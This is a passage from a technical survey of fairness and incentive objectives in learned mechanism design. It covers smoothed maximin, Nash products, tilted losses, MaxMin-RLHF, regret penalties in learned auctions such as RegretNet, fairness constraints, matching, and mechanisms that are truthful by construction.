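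For *n* people, the soft minimum with sharpness α always agrees with maximin when the welfare of the worst-off differs between the two outcomes by more than ln *n*/α. To guarantee agreement for a difference of 0.1 in a population of a thousand, the designer needs a sharpness of about 69. Such a high sharpness makes training more delicate. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) proves for a closely related formula that the maximum curvature eventually grows in proportion to the sharpness, so gradient descent needs smaller steps as the sharpness increases.

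The Atkinson form reverses the ranking of the same pair until inequality aversion reaches about 4.25. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite survey averages of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample of Ontario residents. The surveys were about income, but a designer who used either figure here would choose X.

Economists usually explain an aversion of 3 as a willingness to take eight dollars from one person to give one dollar to someone half as rich, which sounds demanding. It sounds less demanding when described as a limit on how much one person can be made to sacrifice for others. Fleurbaey and Zambrano calculate that, starting from equality, an aversion of 3 protects about 70 per cent of a person's income, however much one other person would gain. The figure falls to 32 per cent when nine others would gain. An aversion of 1 or less protects none of a person's income, however high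 it is, and they note that applied studies often use values of 0.5 and 1. They conjecture that people would choose higher values if researchers asked about the limit on sacrifice instead.

The Kolm-Pollak form has a different weakness. It protects all but a fixed amount of what each person has, so anyone who starts with less than that amount can lose everything. At a sharpness of 1 in the group of ten, the amount is 2.3, so the formula would score an outcome higher even if one person fell from 2 to 0, provided the others gained enough. Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a third family of functions that protects a larger fraction of low incomes than of high ones, above a minimum that the evaluator sets.

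Whenever the soft minimum reverses a strict maximin ranking, it favours the outcome with the lower minimum and larger gains for other people. For someone committed to maximin, this is an unintended normative bias. Others may welcome it, since strict priority for the worst-off is controversial. The soft minimum also has the advantage of always ranking (1, 9) above (1, 5), which the exact minimum treats as equal.

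### The Nash product and its constant

The Nash product multiplies everyone's welfare together. It ranks outcomes the same way as the Atkinson form with an aversion of 1, so it gives the worst-off some priority but doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum above zero. In the group of ten, it ranks policy X above policy Y, with a product of 1,953,125 against 1,024.

Designers usually maximise the logarithm of the product, which is the sum of the logarithms of the welfare levels. If anyone's welfare is zero, the logarithm is minus infinity and gradient descent breaks down. A common repair is to add a constant *c* to each welfare level first. Consider two people and the outcomes (0, 10) and (1, 4). The adjusted products are

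*c*(10 + *c*) = 10*c* + *c*² and (1 + *c*)(4 + *c*) = 4 + 5*c* + *c*².

(1, 4) and (0, 10) score equally when *c* is 0.8. (1, 4) scores higher if the constant is smaller, and (0, 10) if it is larger. A programmer who adds 1 to avoid an error message therefore chooses an objective that ranks (0, 10) above (1, 4), even though it leaves one person with nothing.

A very small constant makes the ranking safer but training harder, because the slope for a person at zero is 1/*c*. At *c* = 0.001 the slope is 1,000, and a single such person can dominate a training step. A very large constant brings the ranking close to that of the plain sum. The constant also makes the ranking depend on the choice of units, which the Nash product's ranking does not. If the designer changes units so that every value doubles, the two outcomes become (0, 20) and (2, 8), and the ranking now switches at *c* = 1.6.

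A mechanism's architecture can make the constant unnecessary. In *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) trained a network to divide resources such as computing time among people who do not pay for them. The training objective is the logarithm of the Nash product, subject to a limit on what anyone can gain by misreporting. The network's last layer solves a convex problem, maximising the sum of log utilities minus a linear term that the earlier layers set to discourage misreporting. This objective is minus infinity for any division that leaves someone with nothing, so the solver never returns such a division. The theoretical guarantees also assume that every utility stays above some positive number.

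The linear term is there because people can gain by lying about their values under the plain Nash product. In an example from the paper, two people divide one unit each of two resources. The first person values them at 1 and ½ per unit, and the second at 1 and ¼. Maximising the Nash product gives the first person all of the second resource and a quarter of the first, so each person has a utility of 0.75. If the first person claims to value the second resource at just over ¼, she gets more of the first, and her true utility rises by about 17 per cent.

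For each update, the architecture requires solving a system of equations whose size grows with the number of people times the number of resources. With 100 people and 10 resources there are 3,010 equations, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the method to problems of modest size.

The Nash product multiplies individual welfare levels. The objective of the AI Economist, a system for learning tax policy, instead multiplies a measure of equality by total output.

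### Welfare-maximising voting rules

Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*, trained some of the first neural voting rules designed to maximize a welfare function. They generated artificial elections with 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 candidates, and drew each voter's utilities from a known distribution. An "oracle" with access to the utilities picked the candidate with the highest social welfare. The networks received only the voters' rankings and learned to predict the oracle's choice.

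An and Du describe these networks as trained to maximise utilitarian or egalitarian welfare. More precisely, the welfare function only determines which answers are correct, and the training loss penalises wrong ones. Anil and Bao therefore didn't need to smooth the welfare function. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that the loss treats all wrong answers equally. Choosing a candidate who is almost as good as the best one is penalised as much as choosing a candidate who leaves some voters with nothing.

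The egalitarian function is also not maximin. Anil and Bao define maximin separately, under the name Rawlsian welfare, but train on total utility with a penalty for the gaps between each voter and the worst-off one. (The printed formula adds this term, although the text calls it a penalty.) If λ is the strength of the penalty, the function equals

(1 − λ) × total utility + λ × number of voters × lowest utility.

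With the ten people above, policy Y scores 20 and policy X scores 46 − 36λ, so Y scores higher only if λ exceeds 0.72. If λ exceeds 1, the total has a negative weight, and a gain for someone already better off lowers the score.

In elections where all patterns of utility were equally likely, the networks picked the egalitarian oracle's candidate 65 or 66 per cent of the time. The Borda count, the best of the four classical rules tested, did so 58 per cent of the time. When voters tended to have one strong favourite, the networks reached 67 or 68 per cent and Borda reached 51 per cent. When voters were nearly indifferent, the networks' lead shrank to between 1 and 4 percentage points, with the networks at 54 to 57 per cent and Borda at 53 per cent.

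Higher accuracy does not imply higher welfare. For the utilitarian function, theorists know the rule with the highest expected welfare, but the networks are more accurate, at 67 to 69 per cent against 65. Anil and Bao explain that the theoretical rule maximises expected welfare, not the number of correct picks. Someone who cares about the worst-off would most want to know what happens in the third of elections where the network picks incorrectly. Anil and Bao call for a careful analysis of worst-case performance before anyone relies on such rules for real decisions.

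### Tilted and worst-group training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the examples in a dataset, which can hide very poor results for a few of them. Li and colleagues replace the average with

(1/*t*) ln[average of *e*^(*t* × loss)],

where *t* is a setting they call the tilt. If each person's loss is her welfare with a minus sign, this is the Kolm-Pollak form with its sign reversed, and *t* is the sharpness. Each example's share of the gradient is proportional to *e*^(*t* × loss). The objective stays convex for a positive tilt if the individual losses are convex in the way they assume, and training took two to three times as long as ordinary training at most.

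Li and colleagues developed the method both for fairness between subgroups, where a positive tilt gives large losses more weight, and for data with errors, where a negative tilt gives them less weight so that a few corrupted examples do not distort the result. The formula gives a large loss the same weight whether it comes from a person in need or a typing mistake. In a mechanism based on people's reports, a positive tilt also rewards people for understating their welfare. At a sharpness of 2, someone who understates her welfare by 1 multiplies her weight by 7.4 relative to everyone else.

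Designers often want to protect groups instead of individuals. Worst-group training minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest average. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes the smooth version, which applies the tilt to each group's average loss and allows groups to overlap. Averaging within groups can hide the people a believer in maximin wants to protect. A group with welfare levels of 0 and 10 has an average of 5, so it looks better off than a group with levels of 4 and 4. The hierarchical version applies a separate tilt inside each group before combining the groups. With a negative tilt inside groups and a positive one between them, the objective can give a badly treated individual almost no weight while protecting the worst-off group.

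Group training also requires group labels, which developers may lack or may not be allowed to collect. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) uses a bound that needs only the size of the smallest group. If that group includes at least 100 of the 1,000 people in a dataset, no group's average loss can exceed the average of the 100 largest losses. Reducing that average therefore lowers the upper limit on the worst-off group's average loss, whoever belongs to it.

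Which policy ranks higher can depend on the assumed size of the worst-off group. In the group of ten, the worst-off tenth is a single person, whose welfare is 1 under policy X and 2 under policy Y, so Y ranks higher. The worst-off fifth is two people, whose average welfare is 3 under X and 2 under Y, so X ranks higher. The people with the largest losses may also have nothing in common except bad luck or faulty data.

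### Max-min preference training

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to language models. It begins with a theorem about ordinary preference training, which fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. Such a model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group supplies. The theorem gives a lower bound on how far the resulting language model falls short of the best one for a group with distinctive tastes. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and falls as its share grows. Other things equal, it is nine times as high for a group that makes up a tenth of the population as for one that makes up nine tenths.

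An experiment with film reviews illustrates the problem. The majority wanted positive reviews of any length, while a minority wanted short reviews of any tone. A short, positive review would have satisfied both groups. But after ordinary training on their combined preferences, GPT-2, a small language model, wrote very positive reviews and did not keep them short.

Chakraborty and colleagues' method first fits several reward models using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group the feedback comes from and refitting each group's reward model. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They report that this outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B.

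The objective keeps the exact minimum, but whom it protects also depends on choices made before the minimum is taken. The number of groups determines who can count as worst-off, and a tiny group with unusual tastes gets as much protection as a large one. Each group's reward is also an average over prompts, so a group can do well overall and still get terrible answers on one subject.

Identifying the worst-off group also requires a common zero for reward scores, which the comparisons do not supply. If 5 is added to all of one group's rewards, they fit that group's comparisons equally well, but the change can alter which group has the lowest average. This problem arises even with the exact minimum, whereas the choice between Kolm-Pollak and Atkinson arises only when the minimum is smoothed.

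### Solving maximin without smoothing

Many maximin problems need no smooth substitute. In the earlier example of the tutor with ten hours to divide, the exact solution gave Ann eight hours and Ben two, for a welfare of 2.83 each. With the Kolm-Pollak form at a sharpness of 1, the best division is about 6.7 hours for Ann and 3.3 for Ben. Ben's welfare rises to 3.63, but Ann's falls to 2.59, which makes her the worst-off. The designer gains nothing from the substitute here, since a standard solver finds the exact answer at once.

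If welfare is linear in what people receive, maximin becomes a linear program. In Zeng and colleagues' example with two people and two resources, maximin gives each person 0.75, as does the Nash product.

Maximin can also be written exactly as a game between two players. One chooses the allocation to maximise a weighted sum of people's welfare, and the other chooses the weights to minimise it. The second player puts weight only on the worst-off, so the first has to raise the minimum. In the tutor's problem, the weights settle at 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben, and a tutor who maximises the sum with those weights will give Ann eight hours and Ben two.

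*MPO* (2025) connects max-min preference training to weighted sums in the same way. Many developers combine several reward models with fixed weights, and choosing the weights that minimise the weighted sum gives the max-min objective. The paper describes practical limitations of both approaches and proposes a way to mix preferences after training instead.

The smooth version is also a game. Li and colleagues show that the tilted loss equals the highest weighted loss the second player can reach after subtracting a penalty for unequal weights, and that this penalty shrinks as the tilt grows. The penalty limits how strongly the second player can favour the worst-off. In the tutor's problem at a sharpness of 1, it holds Ann's weight at 0.74 instead of 0.8.

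The exact methods have guarantees only if welfare is concave in what the designer controls. Welfare is often concave in hours or money but rarely in a neural network's parameters, so a network trained on the exact minimum can still stop at an inferior solution. Smoothing makes training steadier when people's welfare is nearly equal, but it does not remove this problem.

Sampling is a greater obstacle in large populations. Networks usually train on small random batches, and most of these don't include the worst-off person. Suppose a designer compares policies X and Y by the average minimum in random batches of two people out of the ten. Under X, the person at 1 appears in a fifth of the batches, so the average minimum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5, or 4.2. Under Y it is 2. Training on the exact minimum of each batch would favour X, and the designer would need batches of at least eight people to favour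 Y, the maximin choice. If the objective compares a few large groups instead of individuals, every batch can include members of each group, and the designer can track each group's average and train on the lowest.

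## Average penalties for lying and unfairness in learned auctions and matching

Incentive compatibility, like maximin, depends on an extreme case, because a single profitable lie by any bidder violates it. Learned auctions usually replace this requirement with a penalty on the average gain from lying, and designers often relax fairness constraints in the same way.

### How RegretNet trains

RegretNet is a pair of networks that Dütting and colleagues first described in 2017. Its training relies on regret, the most that a bidder could add to her utility (the value of what she receives minus what she pays) by lying while the other bids stay fixed. Incentive compatibility requires zero regret for every bidder in every possible auction, but RegretNet is trained only to bring average regret to zero. Because regret is never negative, an average of exactly zero would rule out profitable lies except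 in cases with zero probability. In practice, training ends with an average slightly above zero, so a bidder may still be able to gain a lot by lying in some auctions.

Kuo, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *ProportionNet*, describe the training in detail. The loss is

−(average revenue) + Σ λᵢ × regretᵢ + (ρ/2) × (Σ regretᵢ)²,

where regretᵢ is bidder *i*'s average regret, λᵢ is a price on it, and ρ sets an extra charge that grows with the square of the total. This is an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method that replaces a constraint with a penalty and raises the price for as long as the constraint fails. Training repeats four steps:

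1. Draw a batch of simulated auctions from the known distribution of values.
2. Give each bidder a random false bid and improve it with 25 steps of gradient ascent on her utility.
3. Treat her gain from the improved lie as her regret, and adjust the networks slightly to lower the loss.
4. At regular intervals, raise each λᵢ by ρ times that bidder's remaining regret.

Suppose every λᵢ is 5, ρ is 1 and regret is close to zero. A change that raises one bidder's average regret by 0.001 adds about 0.005 to the loss, so it lowers the loss overall if revenue rises by more than that. At a regret of 0.001, the next update raises λᵢ by only 0.001, so training may stop long before λᵢ is large enough to remove the last profitable lies. Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, note that the starting values of λ and ρ, and the rate at which ρ grows, control the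 trade-off between revenue and regret. A programmer who tunes these settings is deciding how much revenue justifies a given amount of profitable lying.

The approach is still common. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, describe the usual setup, in which the architecture guarantees simple constraints such as non-negative payments and a penalty enforces truthfulness. *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (2025) extends the penalty to combinatorial auctions, where a bundle can be worth more or less to a bidder than its items are worth separately.

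### What an average allows

Suppose one in 100 types of bidder can gain 0.10 by lying and the rest can gain nothing. Mean regret is 0.001. It is also 0.001 if every type can gain 0.001, although then no bidder has much reason to lie. The squared term in the loss is the same for both auctions because it squares the regret after averaging. If the designer squared each gain before averaging, the penalty would be 100 times as large for the first auction as for the second.

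Researchers also differ in how they combine bidders' regrets. Kuo and colleagues add up the regrets and square the total, while *PreferenceNet* (Peri, Curry and colleagues, 2021) squares each regret before adding. *Deep Learning for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes, 2018) penalises only the highest average regret of any participant. The table shows the squared part of each penalty for two bidders, in millionths and without the factor set by ρ.

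| Squared part of the penalty | Regrets of 0.002 and 0 | Regrets of 0.001 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the sum | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the squares | 4 | 2 |
| Square of the largest | 4 | 1 |

Only the last two penalise a mechanism more when the incentive to lie is concentrated on one bidder. All three first average over each bidder's possible values, so none would reveal the one type in 100.

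A result from *ProportionNet* suggests that concentrated violations occur. For five bidders and five items without a fairness constraint, Kuo and colleagues report a mean regret of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.045. Since regret can't be negative, its mean square can't exceed its mean times its largest value. Even allowing for rounding, this implies that regret was above 0.5 in at least one test auction. Average revenue was 3.67, compared with 3.36 from selling each item separately in the best truthful way. Kuo and colleagues warn that regret was high in this auction, but the mean alone would not have revealed the problem, because it was lower than the 0.008 reported for the same auction with a weak fairness constraint.

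Honest bidders bear part of the harm from such violations. A bidder who could gain 0.10 by lying but tells the truth loses that amount relative to a rival with better software or advice. When someone lies successfully, the seller may receive less, or another bidder may lose an item she would have won. The reported revenue is also unreliable, because it is calculated as if everyone bids truthfully.

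Some regret may be tolerable, because regret can overstate what a bidder can expect to gain by lying. It is calculated as if she chose her bid after seeing all the others. In a sealed-bid auction she bids without seeing them, and a lie that helps against one set of rival bids may hurt against another. This argument is weaker in online advertising, where the same companies bid many times a day and can learn from experience.

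Measuring regret in money also gives more weight to bidders with more at stake. Suppose a small bidder can double her utility from 0.02 to 0.04 by lying, while a large bidder can raise hers from 10 to 10.10. The large bidder's regret adds five times as much to the average, although lying improves her result by only one per cent. Money is a reasonable unit if the designer worries about the seller's losses, but a designer who wants the auction to treat bidders equally could divide each bidder's regret by the typical size of her values before averaging.

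### Reported and actual regret

The average is also only as accurate as the search for lies. With 1,000 possible bids on each of ten items, a bidder has 10³⁰ possible reports, so researchers search by gradient ascent, which can miss profitable lies. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four systems with a better search. The four include ALGnet, which trains an auctioneer against an opponent that looks for lies; RegretFormer, the network from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*; and CITransNet, which uses extra information about bidders and items.

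| System | Bidders and items | Regret with the original search (thousandths) | Regret with the new search (thousandths) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 and 10 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1 |
| RegretNet | 5 and 10 | 4.72 | 5.25 | 1.1 |
| ALGnet | 5 and 10 | 2.48 | 5.19 | 2.1 |
| ALGnet | 3 and 10 | 1.56 | 4.73 | 3 |
| CITransNet | 2 and 5 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6 |
| CITransNet | 3 and 10 | 0.24 | 4.82 | 20 |
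| RegretFormer | 2 and 5 | 1.54 | 42.55 | 28 |
| RegretFormer | 3 and 10 | 5.17 | 365.80 | 71 |
| RegretFormer, stricter setting | 2 and 2 | 0.04 | 18.31 | about 460 |

RegretNet's figures held up because its original search was thorough, with 1,000 random starting points and 2,000 steps from each. RegretFormer's search used a single starting point. When You's group applied ALGnet's search settings to RegretFormer, with three bidders and ten items, measured regret rose from 0.005 to 0.144. The same settings made RegretNet look four times as truthful as it was. Differences between published regret figures may therefore reflect the searches more than the auctions.

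The errors also affect which auction looks best. With three bidders and ten items, RegretFormer's revenue was apparently 12 per cent higher than RegretNet's, at 6.18 against 5.54. With regret at 0.37, much of that advantage probably came from payments that bidders could have avoided by lying.

The new estimator first tries a thousand bids on each item in turn, keeping the bidder's other bids truthful. The gain from the best of these lies is a lower bound on regret. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, this bound was 0.00217, higher than the 0.00156 that the original search found, so that search must have missed profitable lies. The estimator then runs gradient ascent from the best lie for each item and from all of those lies combined. With ten items, that makes 11 starting points, which were enough for RegretNet and ALGnet. RegretFormer needed another 240, some random and some near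 the truthful bid or the combined lie.

For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, the new method took 1.2 hours to reach a regret of 0.00525, while the older type of search took 217 hours to reach almost the same figure. You et al. compared the estimator with an exhaustive search only on ALGnet with two items, where the results were nearly identical. They warn that calculations based on separate items can miss lies that work only in combination, especially in auctions that violate incentive compatibility badly. Since the final search counts only the lies it finds, RegretFormer's regret on the test auctions may be even higher than the table shows. The estimator still reports an average, so a designer would need the largest gains, or at least their distribution, to find the one type in 100.

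### Fairness in advertising auctions

Online advertising auctions sell chances to show ads to particular users, so the people at risk of unfair treatment are often the users, who do not bid. Kuo and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which men saw ads for higher-paid jobs than women did. *ProportionNet* adds a fairness constraint to RegretNet to limit such differences.

The designer groups advertisers into categories, such as employers, and sets a limit for each pair of users. The two users' chances of seeing each advertiser's ad can differ, but the differences across a category must add up to no more than the limit. Similar users get a low limit, and the designer has to decide which similarities matter. For a software job, the designer might count a degree in computer science but not gender.

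The penalty in the loss is weaker than the printed definition of fairness. Suppose Ann sees employer A's ad with probability 0.8 and employer B's with probability 0.2, and Ben's chances are the reverse. The definition adds the two differences of 0.6 to get 1.2. The loss counts only the advertisers that one user sees more often than the other, which gives 0.6. With a limit of 0.7, the allocation violates the definition but incurs no penalty. Whenever two users have the same total chance of seeing an ad in the category, the loss allows differences twice as large as the definition does. Kuo and colleagues treat a limit of 1 as no restriction, which is correct for the loss but not for the definition. A regulator who took a limit from the definition would get less protection than she expected.

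The loss also averages unfairness over simulated auctions, which carries the same risk as averaging regret. With two advertisers, six users and a limit of 0.75, mean unfairness was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.043. By the same calculation as before, total unfairness must have exceeded 0.5 in at least one test auction. The average also doesn't show whether the same users are disadvantaged each time.

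Requiring fairness reduced revenue only modestly in these simulations. With two advertisers and two users, average revenue fell from 0.865 to 0.830, or about four per cent, when both users had to be given equal chances. With three advertisers and four users, the loss was also about four per cent. All the valuations were artificial, so these figures are a poor guide to how much revenue a real advertising platform would lose.

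Peri and colleagues try to learn the fairness criterion from people. They asked 345 survey participants to compare pairs of allocations and trained a network to score allocations accordingly. The auction network's loss then rewards high scores. To choose among versions saved during training, they use a formula that gives a weight of 0.45 to how often the allocations satisfy the preference, 0.45 to low regret and 0.10 to revenue. The formula divides regret by the highest regret seen during training. If that highest regret was 0.5, one extra percentage point of fairness makes up for a rise of 0.005 in mean regret, which is as large as some of the totals in the table above. The formula therefore sets its own penalty for lying, separate from the one in the loss.

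### Group fairness in classifiers

Studies of classifiers, which sort people into categories such as "hire" and "reject", offer more evidence on relaxed fairness constraints. One common standard is the four-fifths rule from American employment law, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of another's. A selection rate is the share of people whose scores exceed a threshold. This makes it a step function of the scores, and designers often replace the step with a sigmoid.

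The substitute can miss extreme discrimination. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.1 above the threshold and everyone in the other scores 0.1 below it. The actual selection rates are 100 per cent and zero, but the ordinary sigmoid gives 0.525 and 0.475, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the smooth version of the rule. Multiplying the scores by 50 before applying the sigmoid gives 0.993 and 0.007, which clearly violates it.

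Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, found the same problem in two datasets. One covered the incomes of 32,561 people, with gender as the protected characteristic, and the other covered 20,798 law students, with race as the protected characteristic. Classifiers trained with an unscaled sigmoid fell well short of the required ratio between the groups' selection rates, while those trained with a closer approximation to the step function nearly reached it. When the scores were multiplied by 50, classifiers trained with either function closely met the requirement.

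They also give a theorem about the gap between two groups' selection rates. If the smooth version of the gap is at most ε, and everyone's smoothed value is within γ of 0 or 1, the theorem says that the actual gap is at most ε + γ. This limit is too low. In the example with scores of 0.1 and −0.1, ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.475, which gives a limit of 0.525, but the actual gap is 1. A corrected calculation gives a limit of (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is close to theirs when γ is small. The practical advice is still to use a function that gives nearly everyone a value close to 0 or 1.

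Khatti and colleagues compared penalties with hard constraints, which the training algorithm has to satisfy instead of trading them off against accuracy. Raising the penalty did not always make the classifier fairer, and finding a suitable penalty took a lot of tuning. Hard constraints gave direct control over the ratio and reduced accuracy less.

These results carry over only partly to auctions. A group's selection rate is an average, so a sufficiently accurate smooth version can reproduce a criterion based on it. Incentive compatibility, however, must hold in every case, and even with a perfect estimate of average regret, a few bidders could still gain a lot by lying.

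### Matching without money

Two-sided matching pairs members of two groups, such as doctors and hospitals, when each side has preferences over the other. A doctor and a hospital that both prefer each other to their assigned partners are called a blocking pair, and they have a reason to abandon the scheme and make their own arrangement. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pairs. Participants usually submit rankings, which a designer has to convert into numbers to learn a matching rule by gradient descent.

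An obvious way to turn rankings into utilities gives 3 points to a first choice, 2 to a second and 1 to a third. Suppose a doctor is certain to get her second choice if she is honest, while a lie would give her equal chances of her first and third choices. Both options are worth 2 points on average, so her measured regret is zero. But if the three hospitals are worth 3, 1.2 and 1 to her, which gives the same ranking, the lie raises her expected utility from 1.2 to 2. With random assignments, a rule can therefore have zero regret on evenly spaced points and still reward lying by doctors who care mainly about their first choice. To rule this out, the designer would have to check every set of utilities that fits the ranking.

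An average is also a poor measure of stability. One could measure a blocking pair by multiplying the doctor's gain in points by the hospital's, and average this over all pairs. With 100 doctors and 100 hospitals, there are 10,000 pairs. If every matching contains one blocking pair in which each side would gain 2 points, the average is 0.0004, but the share of unstable matchings, those with at least one blocking pair, is 100 per cent. That share does not respond to small changes to a matching, so it is hard to train on, but a designer can easily report it after training.

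### Mechanisms that are truthful by construction

Some networks are structured so that lying is unprofitable whatever their parameters. RochetNet, also from Dütting's group, does this for a single bidder by learning a menu. The menu might offer item A or item B for 0.67 each, both for 0.86, or nothing for free. If a bidder reports that A is worth 0.9 to her and B 0.1, the auction gives her A, because her surplus is 0.23, compared with 0.14 for both. Her report can't change the menu, and the auction always selects the best entry for the values she reports, so lying can't get her an entry she prefers. The designer can therefore train on revenue alone, without a penalty for regret.

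Peri and colleagues note that researchers have used such networks to find single-bidder auctions and then proved those auctions optimal, but that the guarantee does not apply to the general networks needed for several bidders. One difficulty is that two bidders may choose the same item from their separate menus.

An affine maximiser avoids this by choosing one allocation for everyone. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, learn a list of possible allocations (which may be lotteries), a weight for each bidder and a bonus for each allocation. The auction chooses the allocation *a* with the highest total of

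Σ *w*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*a*) + bonus(*a*),

where *v*ᵢ(*a*) is the value that bidder *i* reports for *a* and *w*ᵢ is her weight. To find a bidder's payment, the auction calculates how much her presence reduces the rest of this total and divides by her weight.

Suppose two bidders with equal weights bid 0.8 and 0.3 for one item, and leaving it unsold has a bonus of 0.5. The first bidder wins. Without her, the best total would have been 0.5, so she pays 0.5, and the bonus acts as a reserve price. A bidder can't gain by lying because her utility, multiplied by her weight, equals the total that the auction maximises minus an amount she can't influence. If she reports her true values, the outcome that maximises the total is also the best one for her.

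A truthful auction can still be unfair. If the second bidder has a weight of 2, her bid of 0.5 beats a bid of 0.8, and she pays 0.4. Using only affine maximisers can also reduce revenue, because the best auction may not be one. When bidders' values come from different distributions, Myerson's optimal auction for a single item may compare curved functions of their bids, which weights and bonuses can't reproduce.

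Golowich's group compared the two approaches on a problem without payments, choosing locations for public facilities along a line. With one facility, choosing the median of people's preferred locations is truthful, because someone to the left of the median can only push it further away by claiming to be on the right. One network, MoulinNet, learns from a family of truthful rules that generalise the median. The other can represent a much wider range of rules but relies on a penalty for regret. With five people and three facilities, the average distance to the nearest facility was 0.035 under MoulinNet and 0.038 under the penalised network, so guaranteeing truthfulness did not increase the distance. With four facilities, the average was 0.0188 under MoulinNet and 0.0177 under the penalised network. The penalised network's regret was then 0.0024, about 14 per cent of its average distance, although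 Golowich and colleagues describe its regret as often negligible. They found the more flexible network particularly useful when some people's distances were weighted more heavily or when people's preferences were correlated.

Truthful designs have since become more ambitious. Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues (2026), in *MIRT*, list affine maximisers, menus for several bidders (which are more general but need more computation), and mechanisms that deal with bidders in sequence. Their system arranges ads and ordinary posts in a social media feed, where the posts around an ad affect how many people click on it. A transformer proposes a set of feeds without seeing the bids. The auction then picks the feed with the highest reported welfare and charges advertisers as an affine maximiser with equal weights would, treating the welfare from each feed's ordinary posts as that feed's bonus. Advertisers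 can't gain by lying, because their bids don't affect which feeds are available.

Elahi and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, tested it on artificial data against their own versions of two earlier systems, CGA and NGA, which use penalties. In the standard setting with 256 possible feeds, welfare was 32.5, compared with 31.1 for both CGA and NGA. Under those two systems, advertisers could gain more than ten per cent of their utility by lying. Elahi and colleagues say that better settings might reduce this gain, and that their search may have missed some lies.

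The effect on payments varied with the distribution of bids. With the standard distribution, advertisers paid 15 per cent less under the truthful system (2.76) than under CGA (3.26). With uniformly distributed bids, they paid more under the truthful system (7.14) than under CGA (6.35). The quality of the proposed feeds was important, since a truthful auction that chose from 32 random feeds achieved a welfare of only 27.2.

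The guarantee covers only the bids. The transformer also uses the ads' content and estimated quality, so an advertiser who can manipulate those may still influence which feeds are available. Payments depend on predicted click rates too, and if the predictions are wrong, honest bidding may no longer be an advertiser's best choice.

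## Ways to keep the exact criterion

Menus and affine maximisers need no penalty for lying because their structure makes lying unprofitable. A designer can sometimes build other criteria into a mechanism in the same way. Where that is impossible, she can limit learning to people's preferences and apply an exact rule to them, search for a good mechanism without using the criterion's gradient, or train the mechanism to win people's votes.

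### Requirements built into the network

Equal treatment of voters is one of the easiest requirements to build in. The network processes every ballot with the same formula and adds up the results before it calculates anything else. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so exchanging two voters' ballots cannot change the outcome, whatever the network's parameters. To treat options alike, the network can apply one formula to each option's head-to-head results to get its score. Renaming the options then only renames the scores. An and Du cite auction networks with built-in symmetry that learned from fewer examples and earned more revenue than networks without it.

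A symmetric rule cannot always name a single winner. If one voter ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, a network that treats both voters and both options alike has to return a tie or a lottery. A programmer who breaks the tie by picking the first option on the list gives up equal treatment of options. Symmetry also leaves most ethical questions open, since the Borda count, the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule are all symmetric.

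Some requirements need a whole procedure instead of a symmetrical formula. In round robin, people take turns to pick their favourite remaining item. Suppose Ann values a bicycle, a desk, a lamp and a kettle at 10, 6, 3 and 1, and Ben values them at 9, 7, 4 and 2. If Ann picks first, she gets the bicycle and the lamp, and Ben gets the desk and the kettle. Ben values his own items at 9 and Ann's at 13, so he envies her. He wouldn't envy her without the bicycle, because the lamp is worth 4 to him. Economists call an allocation envy-free up to one good if removing one item from the other person's bundle would end any envy. Round robin always produces such an allocation when a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values. If we ignore Ann's first pick, Ben picks before her in every round, so he has no reason to envy the rest of her items.

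If Ben picks first, he gets the bicycle and the lamp, and the allocation is still envy-free up to one good. Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network*, use this freedom to train a network that chooses the picking order from people's reported values. A pick is a discrete choice, so during training they replace it with fractional shares. At a temperature of 5, Ann's first pick would give her 54 per cent of the bicycle, 24 per cent of the desk and less of the other items, and Ben would pick from what remained. They smooth the order in a similar way. In use, the mechanism sorts people exactly and each person takes whole items, so the fairness guarantee holds for any network parameters, even before training.

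In simulations with 15 or 30 people, Maruo's group trained the learned round robin to imitate allocations that maximised total reported value, and compared it with a network that had a penalty for envy in its loss. The penalised network almost never produced an allocation that was envy-free up to one good, while the learned round robin always did and also matched the examples more closely. The examples probably explain much of this failure. Each simulated person valued all the items about equally, but some people valued everything more highly than others did, so the total was highest when nearly everything went to one person. Training the penalised network therefore meant trading fairness against imitation of unfair allocations.

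The guarantee is weak when there are fewer items than people. In one training setting, with 5 items for 15 people, the first five people in the order got one item each and the other ten got nothing. This is still envy-free up to one good, because removing a person's only item leaves nothing to envy. The learned order also tended to favour people who reported high values, which may give everyone a reason to exaggerate. Under a fixed order, doubling all of one's reported values would make no difference, because picks depend only on which items a person likes best.

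A designer can use this approach only if she knows a procedure that provably meets the requirement and still leaves something to learn. The procedure may also exclude good mechanisms. For example, round robin cannot produce every allocation that is envy-free up to one good. An and Du describe a similar trade-off for incentive compatibility, and add that truthful structures need less computing power than penalties.

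### Exact rules applied to predicted preferences

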